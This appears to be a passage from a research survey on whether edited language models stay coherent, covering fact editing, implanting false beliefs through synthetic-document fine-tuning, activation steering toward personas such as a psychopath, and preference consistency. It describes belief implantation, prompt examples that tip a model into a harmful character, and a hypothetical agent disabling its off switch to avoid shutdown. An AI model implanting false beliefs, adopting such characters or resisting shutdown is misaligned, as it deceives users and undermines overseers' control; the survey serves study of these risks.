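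Credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate than they need to be. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Inaccuracy can be measured by adding up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model's inaccuracy is then 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, give 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are credences that obey them and are more accurate whichever claims are true.

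### Whether these norms apply to language models

Hofweber and colleagues have two reasons for thinking that norms of rationality don't apply to models that have only learned to predict text. If they are right, such a model can't violate those norms, just as a toaster can't.

The first reason is that beliefs are supposed to be true. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A pretrained model's internal states serve to predict text. If an inaccurate picture of the world helped the model predict text better, it would be serving its purpose, so it wouldn't be a belief. The second reason is that people learn from a world that contains no contradictions, while models learn from text that is full of them, so a model that learned its training data faithfully would be inconsistent too.

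Hofweber and colleagues make an exception for models fine-tuned with human feedback that rewards truthful answers. The internal states of these models are also supposed to be true, so the norms of consistency and probability apply to them. Selecting training texts for their truth could have the same effect. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward what they believe is true, which isn't always true.

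Hofweber and colleagues argue that the norm of revising beliefs in line with evidence does not yet apply even to fine-tuned models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. An edit is a change that a developer makes, rather than a conclusion that the model reaches. The model's beliefs should still be coherent however it came to hold them, so an edited model can be faulted for incoherence, but not for changing its beliefs without good reason.

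A model whose answers clearly contradict each other may be irrational, or it may be reproducing a contradiction in its training data. To tell which, researchers need a model whose training data they control.

### Why the right result of a fact edit is hard to define

The standard way to test a fact edit is to check whether the model gives the new answer, changes its answers about related facts where it should, and keeps its answers about unrelated facts the same. Hase and colleagues describe twelve problems with this approach, several of which make it hard to say what the related answers should be.

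Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The edit doesn't settle which, so there is no agreed probability that the model should now give to "Obama is American". Simple edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places.

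For more extreme edits, nobody can even list the possibilities. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese. It is then unclear whether the model should believe that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or what it should believe about how the solar system formed. Developers who want to be able to change any belief would learn most from testing edits like this one, but they have no standard for judging the results.

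The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. If every raven anyone has seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that this object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. The same discovery is almost no evidence for that conclusion if billions of objects remain unseen. Two rational believers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact, so an odd conclusion from an edited model may reflect its background beliefs rather than a faulty edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier research on fact editing that had checked for this.

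Finally, an edit gives the model a claim without context, such as who made it or whether they were joking. A person who heard that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in London would want to know both. Developers also want a model to accept their corrections but resist false claims from untrustworthy users, and the standard test does not distinguish between these cases.

### An artificial world with known answers

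Hase and colleagues avoided these problems by building a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer to every question:

1. They took about 100,000 facts from Wikidata, an open database, and linked ten types of fact in five pairs. For example, where a person studied affects which occupation they are likely to have.
2. They turned the facts into a training set of 204 million tokens. Ten simple sentences covered each fact, and up to four of them could be wrong. Other sentences called claims true or false, or combined them with "and", "or" and "not".
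3. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this text alone. It memorised more than 90% of the facts.
4. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to calculate what a rational reader should believe, before and after each edit.
5. They edited the language model with a small change to its weights, trained for 40 steps to produce the new fact, and compared its answers with the Bayesian model's. They did this for 5,000 test cases.

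The Bayesian model works by counting. It adds 1 to the number of times it has seen each possible answer and divides by the total. For a fact that depends on another, such as an occupation, it averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

As a simplified example, suppose there are only two schools, and nine sentences place a woman at school A and one at school B. The probability that she attended B is (1 + 1)/12, or about 17%. If 80% of A's graduates and 10% of B's are architects, the probability that she is an architect is 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.1, or about 68%.

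Now a developer edits her school to B. The Bayesian model treats the edit as just enough extra sightings of B to raise its probability to at least 95%. That takes 188 sightings, since (2 + 188)/(12 + 188) = 0.95. The probability that she is an architect should then fall to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 14%.

The table shows the results of the real edits. Accuracy is how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's, and error is the average gap between their probabilities. The last two rows cover only the edits that should have changed the answer to the related question, as in the example.

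| | Accuracy, before → after | Error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, all edits | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| Related fact, all edits | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| Same type of fact, different subject | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Edited fact, related answer should change | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Related fact, related answer should change | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.34 → 0.59 |

The edits always produced the new fact and hardly affected other subjects, so they would do well on a test of only those two things. But when a related answer should have changed, it changed correctly only 1% of the time. In one case, an edit changed the university of a person named Grace Stone Coates. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model's answer did not change accordingly.

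The edit didn't even carry over to another form of the same fact. A coherent model would give a fact the same probability as the statement that the fact is true. The average gap between the two was already 0.40 before editing and rose to 0.52 afterward. Errors on sentences with "and", "or" and "not" barely changed, but this is weak evidence about the effect of editing, because the model had apparently never learned what those words mean.

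Hase and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because the model has never learned to revise related facts when one fact changes. Its ordinary training consists mostly of predicting text and never requires it to work out what else must change. Fact editing only adds brief training to predict one particular sentence.

The results come from one editing method and a tiny model, and Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better. A model trained only to predict text also has no beliefs by Hofweber and colleagues' standard. The experiment therefore shows incoherent answers rather than irrationality, although the practical problem is the same for someone relying on those answers.

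### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning, a newer method, gives the model much more to learn from than one sentence. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all take a false claim for granted. Developers then train the target model on them. This method doesn't edit chosen activations, but it shows what a more successful change of belief looks like.

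Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making Llama-3.3-70B believe 24 false claims:

- The most convincing of 20 system prompts.
- AlphaEdit, an advanced method for editing facts directly in the weights.
- Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The claims ranged from invented recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each claim, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. This deals with the problem of many possible worlds, because the developer chooses which one the model should believe in. For instance, the developer can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length under the different law of gravity.

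Slocum and colleagues tested whether a belief spread by asking questions that depended on it only indirectly. Models that were supposed to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both prompting and synthetic documents usually led the model to use the false claim. AlphaEdit did poorly. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, much as Hase and colleagues' edits did.

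However, the descriptions included some of each claim's implications, so the model may have learned answers from the documents that it would not have worked out itself. A stricter test would use only questions about implications that were left out of every document.

The evidence on more distant beliefs is mixed. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used probes to measure how training a model to hold one belief affects its other beliefs. For example, training a model to believe that astronomers found a new planet in 2025 might also raise its credence that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. The post reports that in a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs consistently changed in the expected direction, but unrelated ones changed too. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones didn't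 always change. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that training models on liberal or conservative conversations changed their views less on more distant topics, but still affected their results on a test of gender bias.

A model can also recall an implanted fact when asked directly but fail to use it during a task where it matters, as Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. For example, a model trained on documents about European regulators preferring cautious programming might not apply this when asked to rewrite a piece of software. Training on documents about that specific kind of task improved recall. This fix is useful, but the developer is then supplying a connection that a model with coherent beliefs would make unaided.

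### Whether an implanted belief survives challenge

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models would keep the false beliefs when challenged. They told models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given the belief only through a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, except when the claim was among the most obviously false, and some tried to persuade the model arguing against them.

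Reasoning for longer did little to make an edited model reject false claims. Researchers implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B, told it to look for contradictions, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. When asked about cakes, the model acknowledged that the usual advice was 350°F but still chose 450°F.

A model that keeps a belief when challenged holds it firmly, but may not be responding well to evidence. A model that ignores a sound argument fails the third condition for coherence. But the model was trained on tens of thousands of documents supporting the claim, so it might be reasonable for it to distrust one opponent. To distinguish reasonable distrust from a failure to respond to evidence, researchers could present counterevidence of different strengths and check whether the model's credence falls further when the evidence is stronger.

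Some implanted beliefs were incoherent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Results from probes were also mixed. A probe trained to separate ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same when the claims were introduced by prompting, even though the model abandoned those beliefs under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a stable belief. In a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter model, Slocum and colleagues searched for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but for none of the invented recent events and only two of the five false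 versions of earlier events.

A direction that separates the two does not prove disbelief, because the probe may have picked up on the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that researchers can identify the subject from those biases.

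### One model that believes what its prompt tells it

Training on synthetic documents must be repeated for every new claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed in a marked section of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with the matching claim placed in that section before each document, and then tested it with new claims.

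An answer counted as belief only if it used the claim without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about indirect consequences, the trained model did almost as well as models trained separately on each claim, except on events after its original training data ended. It abandoned claims more easily when the user pushed back.

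To check what the model represented internally, Sutradhar and Roger translated its middle-layer activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. A false claim in the prompt brought up many such words in the original model, but in the trained model they appeared about as strongly for a false claim as for a true one.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using a claim without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but it created the same difficulty as training against a probe. The model may have come to believe the claims more fully, or it may only have learned not to mention their source.

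Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented things that no model could have read about. Models trained on synthetic documents for a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell the difference, although they scored about the same as before on three general benchmarks. The model trained to believe its prompt kept most of this ability. Implanting one false belief may therefore also make a model worse at judging what exists in general. Højmark and Scheurer, using other models, did find lower benchmark scores, and between 2% and 10% of one model's answers ended in gibberish.

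### Steering as a change of starting belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering changes what a model believes before it sees any evidence, and that examples in the prompt then supply the evidence.

In their main experiments, the belief is about which character the model should answer as. They asked each model whether it would make statements typical of a character such as a psychopath. Before each question, they put up to 128 example questions with answers that fitted the character, because enough examples can get a model to adopt a role that its training discourages.

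Their formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of a belief's probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. In this form, Bayes' theorem is simple addition: the log-odds after seeing evidence are the log-odds before it, called the prior, plus a number for the strength of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues add a term for steering:

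log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

- b is the model's prior, without steering or examples.
- m is the steering strength, and a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength.
- N is the number of examples in the prompt.
- γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α makes each further example count for less.

The probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The steering term follows from the idea that a concept is a direction in the model's activations. If the model's log-odds for a concept depend linearly on the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, adding m units of that direction changes the log-odds by the same amount for any text. Each additional example counts for less than the one before, in line with earlier studies which found that language models' predictions improve more and more slowly as the prompt gets longer.

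Suppose the prior probability of a character is 1%. Steering adds 2 to the log-odds, and examples in the prompt add 3.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.6 | 1% |
| Steering only | −2.6 | 7% |
| Examples only | −1.6 | 17% |
| Both | 0.4 | 60% |

Steering raises the probability by 6 percentage points without the examples and by 43 points with them. The log-odds rise by 2 in both cases, but probability plotted against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, which is much steeper near 50% than near 0%.

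### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone convinced that life has no meaning. They fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour at some steering strengths and predicted its behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. It was 0.97 to 0.98 for two other models of similar size and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

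The formula also worked outside these characters. The correlation was 0.96 when examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

The formula can predict when a behaviour will take over. The log-odds reach zero, and the probability reaches 50%, at

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

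If γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples. With the prior from the example and no steering, N* is 4.6², or about 21.2, so it takes 22 examples to tip the balance. Steering that adds 2 reduces this to 7, and steering against the character, which subtracts 2, raises it to 44.

| Examples in the prompt | Without steering | With steering of +2 |
|---|---|---|
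| 0 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 36% |
| 9 | 17% | 60% |
| 16 | 36% | 80% |
| 25 | 60% | 92% |

A developer who tested this edit with an empty prompt would see the behaviour in 7% of answers and might consider the edit safe. But after nine examples of the behaviour in a conversation, most answers would show it. The model's behaviour changes abruptly even though its log-odds follow the same rule throughout. Similarly, steering against a harmful character means an attacker needs more examples, but a long enough prompt can supply them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual tipping points was 0.97, so measurements with short prompts and weak steering could help a developer anticipate such changes.

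### What the Bayesian account leaves untested

The results support the view that steering and examples make separate, additive contributions, but the high correlations don't show that steered models revise their beliefs rationally. The researchers fitted γ and α to each model's behaviour, so the formula would fit equally well if a model gave examples twice the weight they deserved. Under the account's own assumptions about evidence, an ideal Bayesian would give every example the same weight, and the formula includes α because the models don't.

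All the examples in the main experiments also supported the character. If half of them had contradicted it, a rational reader's belief would have changed little. Testing a steered model on mixed evidence would show whether it still accounts for all of the evidence properly or responds mainly to examples that fit the direction of the edit.

The account also covers only one belief at a time. A coherent believer who became more confident of one claim would become more confident of whatever follows from it. For example, steering a model towards the belief that a patient has a certain disease should also change its expectations about symptoms and test results. Bigelow and colleagues did not measure whether steering affects related beliefs in this way, so it is unknown whether steered models would fail Hase and colleagues' test of related facts.

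The formula describes averages over many prompts, not individual answers, and holds only for moderate steering. Stronger steering pushed the model's answers towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even with many examples in the prompt, which fits the general loss of accuracy at high strengths. On one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The predictions covered new steering strengths for characters already measured, so a developer would need some measurements of a new character before using the formula.

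### Steering towards better logic

Some edits aim to make a model's judgements more coherent. Language models, like people, tend to judge an argument by how plausible its conclusion is. They may reject "All things that have fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore dolphins live in the desert", although the conclusion follows from the premises, and accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", although the conclusion doesn't follow.

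Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reduced this bias by steering. They paired each argument with an abstract version, such as "All X need Y", and trained small networks to predict an activation suited to the abstract version from the activation for the ordinary one. While the model read a new argument, they blended the predicted activation into several middle layers.

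Each model's score was its accuracy multiplied by 1 minus its bias. The bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments whose validity matches the plausibility of the conclusion and arguments where the two conflict. Across six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, steering raised the average score on English arguments from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100. Asking models to reason step by step gave 72.0, and fine-tuning gave 95.9. The small networks used for steering learned only from English, but they also raised the average from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

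This is the clearest evidence that an edit need not make a model less coherent, but it doesn't show how the improvement came about. During training, the researchers matched each argument with abstract examples of the same validity and pushed it away from examples of the opposite validity. The small networks could therefore have learned to recognise valid arguments themselves and pass the result to the model, which would improve its answers without improving its reasoning. Testing forms of argument missing from the training data would help to show whether the model's reasoning improved, because the networks could not have learned directly which of those forms were valid.

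## Whether edited models make consistent choices

A model's choices can be inconsistent even when its beliefs are consistent. It might predict exactly what three investments will pay and still prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If an edit caused such preferences, nobody could describe the model as pursuing any stable goal, good or bad.

### What consistent choice requires

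Decision theorists usually ask a consistent chooser to meet at least three conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change which one the chooser prefers. Someone who prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 should also prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing.

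John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a chooser that meets these conditions, plus a technical one called continuity, acts as if it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a model managing a fund prefers asset A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any asset for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1. The model has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that the person who delegated the decisions to the model bears the loss.

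The standard objection is that a chooser with foresight would foresee the result of the trades and refuse the first one. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more broadly that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit choosers with foresight, but they still disagree about whether these work. A language model may lack this foresight. If each offer arrives in a separate conversation, the model has no record of the earlier trades.

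### The argument that some edits cost rationality

There is a theoretical reason to expect some edits to make an agent choose worse:

1. A good plan takes account of everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is and how much it matters.
2. Some edits make an agent plan as if an event could not happen, or as if nothing that followed it mattered.
3. The event can still happen, and some plans turn out worse than others when it does.
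4. The edited agent will therefore sometimes choose a plan that an unedited agent with the same original goals would reject.

The clearest examples come from theoretical work on shutting agents down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a design that would give an agent no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke later described several "indifference" methods, including effective disbelief, which makes an agent behave as if a chosen event could never happen.

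As an invented case, suppose operators switch an agent off on 20% of nights. Someone offers it a nightly bet that pays $10 if it stays on and costs $100 if it is switched off. The bet's average value is

0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $100 = −$12

An agent that gives shutdown a probability of zero values the bet at $10 and accepts it every night, losing about $1,200 over a hundred nights. It would also refuse to spend $1 to back up $50 worth of work that a shutdown would destroy, although the backup is worth $10 on average.

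A partial edit can also have this effect. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a belief. Subtracting 2 would lower the probability the agent assigns to shutdown from 20% to about 3%, and the bet would then seem worth about $6.40. The agent accepts the bet whenever that probability is below 10/110, or about 9%.

### Changing beliefs and changing preferences

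A developer could get the same behaviour without touching the agent's beliefs. Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's that *Corrigibility* analyses, changes what the agent values instead. It pays the agent an imaginary compensation, c, whenever it is switched off. Write p for the probability of shutdown, N for the value the agent expects from an action if it stays on, and S for the value if it is switched off. The action's value is then

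(1 − p)N + p(S + c), where c = N − S

Substituting for c leaves only N, so neither the probability of shutdown nor its consequences affect the agent's choice. In the bet, N is 10, S is −100 and c is 110, so the agent values it at $10 and accepts.

Both agents accept the same losing bet, but only the first is mistaken. It has a false belief, which it should give up after being switched off a few times. If the edit prevents this, the agent will keep losing money by its own standards. The second agent correctly expects to lose $100 one night in five and doesn't mind. In this example its choices meet all the conditions for consistency, so the $12 is a loss to the operator rather than a failure of the agent's reasoning. The argument therefore shows only that edits to beliefs can make an agent irrational. An edit that makes an agent more cautious or more generous gives it different goals, which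 it can pursue just as coherently.

Developers may also want the agent to stop maximising its original goal. Suppose the agent earns $100 each night it stays on and can disable its off switch for $1. An ordinary maximiser disables the switch because it expects $99 if it does and $80 if it doesn't. The indifferent agent disregards the possibility of shutdown, so it compares $99 with $100 and leaves the switch alone. The same disregard for shutdown makes it accept a bad bet.

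Language models have no separate settings for beliefs and preferences, so it may be unclear which an edit has changed. A model steered towards taking risks could be underestimating the chance of losing or giving less weight to losses, and its choices in a few gambles would look the same either way.

### How consistent models are without edits

An edit can only reduce consistency that the model had to begin with. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured it by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They used a set of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for wavering. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

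P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

More capable models were more consistent. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

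Later work by Buchanan and Foster qualifies these results. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. Transitivity was high, with scores from 0.86 to 1.00. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one because of its position in the list. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other. Scores on this test, which differs from the independence condition above, ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

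Consistent preferences may also have little effect outside the questions that reveal them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. An edit could therefore have unexpected effects on a model's work while leaving its stated preferences consistent, or make those preferences inconsistent without such effects.

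### Studies that measured only the direction of change

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used a model's own choices to find a direction for its attitude to risk. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B:

1. Offer the model two gambles with different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. Keep the one it chooses, replace the other with a random new gamble, and repeat for 3,000 choices. The model keeps the gambles it likes for longer, so how often each kind appears shows how much it likes them.
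2. Record the model's activations when it rates the appeal of each gamble, and use regression to find a direction that predicts these preferences.
3. Add or subtract the direction while the model answers new questions.

Adding the direction made the model choose the risky option more often in four classic gambles, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The same method also changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping. A direction computed from lists of words like "danger" and "safety" hardly affected the model's choices between gambles.

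Zhu and colleagues measured how far the choices moved but did not test whether they stayed consistent. The unsteered model's preferences already fitted neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose under risk, so any later test would need the unsteered model as a baseline. A simple, direct test of independence would add the choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, then compare the answers to this pair and the original one at each steering strength.

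Steering a model along a direction for risk doesn't always change its choices. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports no effect on risk-taking in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, although the experiment covered only one layer and steered only the last token.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-27B's choices between two tasks, using a direction that predicts which tasks it prefers. They added the direction to the tokens describing one task (the steered task) and subtracted it from those describing the other. Across the range of steering strengths, the model's rate of choosing the steered task went from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions had no effect.

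This experiment measured control over choices between single pairs of tasks. Whether the choices would form a consistent ranking depends on how an operator uses the edit. If each task gets a fixed boost, regardless of which task it is paired with, the new ranking could be as orderly as the old one. But an operator who boosted A against B, B against C, and C against A would create a cycle, because steering almost completely determines each choice.

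### Consistency after fine-tuning

Buchanan and Foster did repeat their consistency tests after an intervention, but they changed the weights rather than the activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to value a portfolio by the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Consider one portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 7% and 45%. With β at 0.0001, the values are 4.99 and 6.79, so the model should choose the second. With β at 0.0045, they are 4.44 and −2.33, so it should choose the first. Both rankings are consistent, although they disagree.

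The researchers trained one model for each of these two values of β. On new portfolios, the models' choices implied values within about 13% of the lower target and 1% of the higher one. The table gives their consistency scores, where 1 is perfect.

| | Original model | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Treats identical options alike | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
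| Unaffected by a worse third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The models learned new attitudes to risk without becoming less consistent overall, which supports the claim that a changed preference can be coherent. But their training rewarded them for following a consistent formula on the same kind of question used to test them. Adding a steering vector does not train a model to follow a formula, so the result may not apply to steering.

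Mazeika and colleagues also fine-tuned a model of this size to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The model therefore acted on its preferences somewhat less often, but this share doesn't measure whether those preferences contradict one another.

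### Steering preferences with prompts

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured the consistency of models' medical decisions before and after steering, but they steered with prompts rather than by editing internal representations. The models estimated the probability that a patient had a disease and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then inferred the penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that would best explain the choices.

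For example, suppose diagnosing a disease that is absent costs 1, ruling out one that is present costs 4, and deferring costs 0.5. If the model gives the disease a probability of 30%, diagnosing it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and deferring costs 0.5, so a consistent model would defer. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lowest expected cost, given its fitted costs.

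| Model | No steering | Prompt states the costs | Prompt states the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 77.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 98.8% |

Telling the models which costs to use made only one of the four less consistent, but it did not reliably make them adopt those costs. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the fitted costs moved away from the requested ones in 25% of settings. A model's choices can therefore be fairly consistent without reflecting the costs the operator requested.

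The prompts that stated the true probability were meant to change only the models' beliefs, but they also changed the models' fitted preferences, so that the models acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty. Predictions that assumed fixed preferences had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit of these prompts, while predictions that allowed for the change in preferences had a correlation of 0.75. Since even prompts that supply a single number changed more than beliefs, developers have little reason to assume that an edit to activations will change beliefs alone.

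Prompts can also make a model's choices match its stated values less closely. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave each model a system prompt containing its own stated ranking of 16 values. This reduced the agreement between stated values and actual choices in many models, including all the Claude models tested.

### A direct test of steering

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B made consistent choices with and without edits to its activations. They gave it questions testing completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and measured the share of its decisions that satisfied these conditions. They then repeated the test while either adding directions for emotions such as fear and anger to the activations or using prompts to induce the same emotions.

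Both methods lowered the score modestly, and stronger steering lowered it more. Tak and colleagues conclude that emotional steering partly disrupts the model's preferences rather than only replacing them with different ones.

Their experiments with gambles suggest how both could happen. When prompted to feel fear, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. Steering with the fear direction made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the gamble became more valuable. Part of this change is compatible with expected utility theory. The researchers modelled the value of winning x dollars as x^ρ, and steering towards fear lowered ρ from about 1. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, $100 has a value of 10 and $25 has a value of 5, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same as a certain $25. A model with these values avoids risk but chooses consistently. But fear steering also made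 the model give too little weight to small and moderate probabilities. Expected utility theory requires weights in proportion to the probabilities, so this part of the change breaks the independence condition.

The lower scores may also partly reflect confusion. In one published example, the researchers steered the larger Qwen3-8B strongly towards fear and asked whether it would rather have $105 tomorrow or $100 today. The model repeated the instructions, described itself as shaking, and lost track of whether to pick the better or the worse option. A model that misreads questions will give inconsistent answers whatever its preferences. Researchers could better separate the two causes by also steering with random directions of the same length and checking that the model can still restate each question correctly.

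Reasoning affected consistency more than emotional steering. Models that reasoned before answering consistently scored higher than those that answered immediately, which Tak and colleagues say often failed even basic requirements. This seems to conflict with the high transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found in immediate answers. But Buchanan and Foster's questions all compared portfolios described in the same way, while Tak and colleagues used some questions with a clear goal and others that left more room for interpretation.

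This is weak evidence for a general claim about editing. It comes from emotion directions in a model with 4 billion parameters, while the theoretical argument is about edits that make an agent disregard an event. Whether such edits make language models choose less rationally is largely untested. The closest real example is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness, but those experiments measured misbehaviour rather than how well the model planned.

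Researchers could test consistency directly by steering a model away from expecting some event, such as the cancellation of its task, then asking it for the event's probability and offering it bets on the event at various odds. If the stated probability fell and the bets changed to match, the edit would have changed a belief, and the model's choices would be consistent with that mistaken belief. If the bets changed while the stated probability stayed accurate, the edit might have changed the model's preferences instead. Repeating the bets with different stakes and wordings would show whether those new preferences were consistent.

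## Whether edits make models easier or harder to control

A model can make consistent choices and still be hard to control, because it may consistently do something other than what the operator wanted. Four separate tests show how much control an edit gives:

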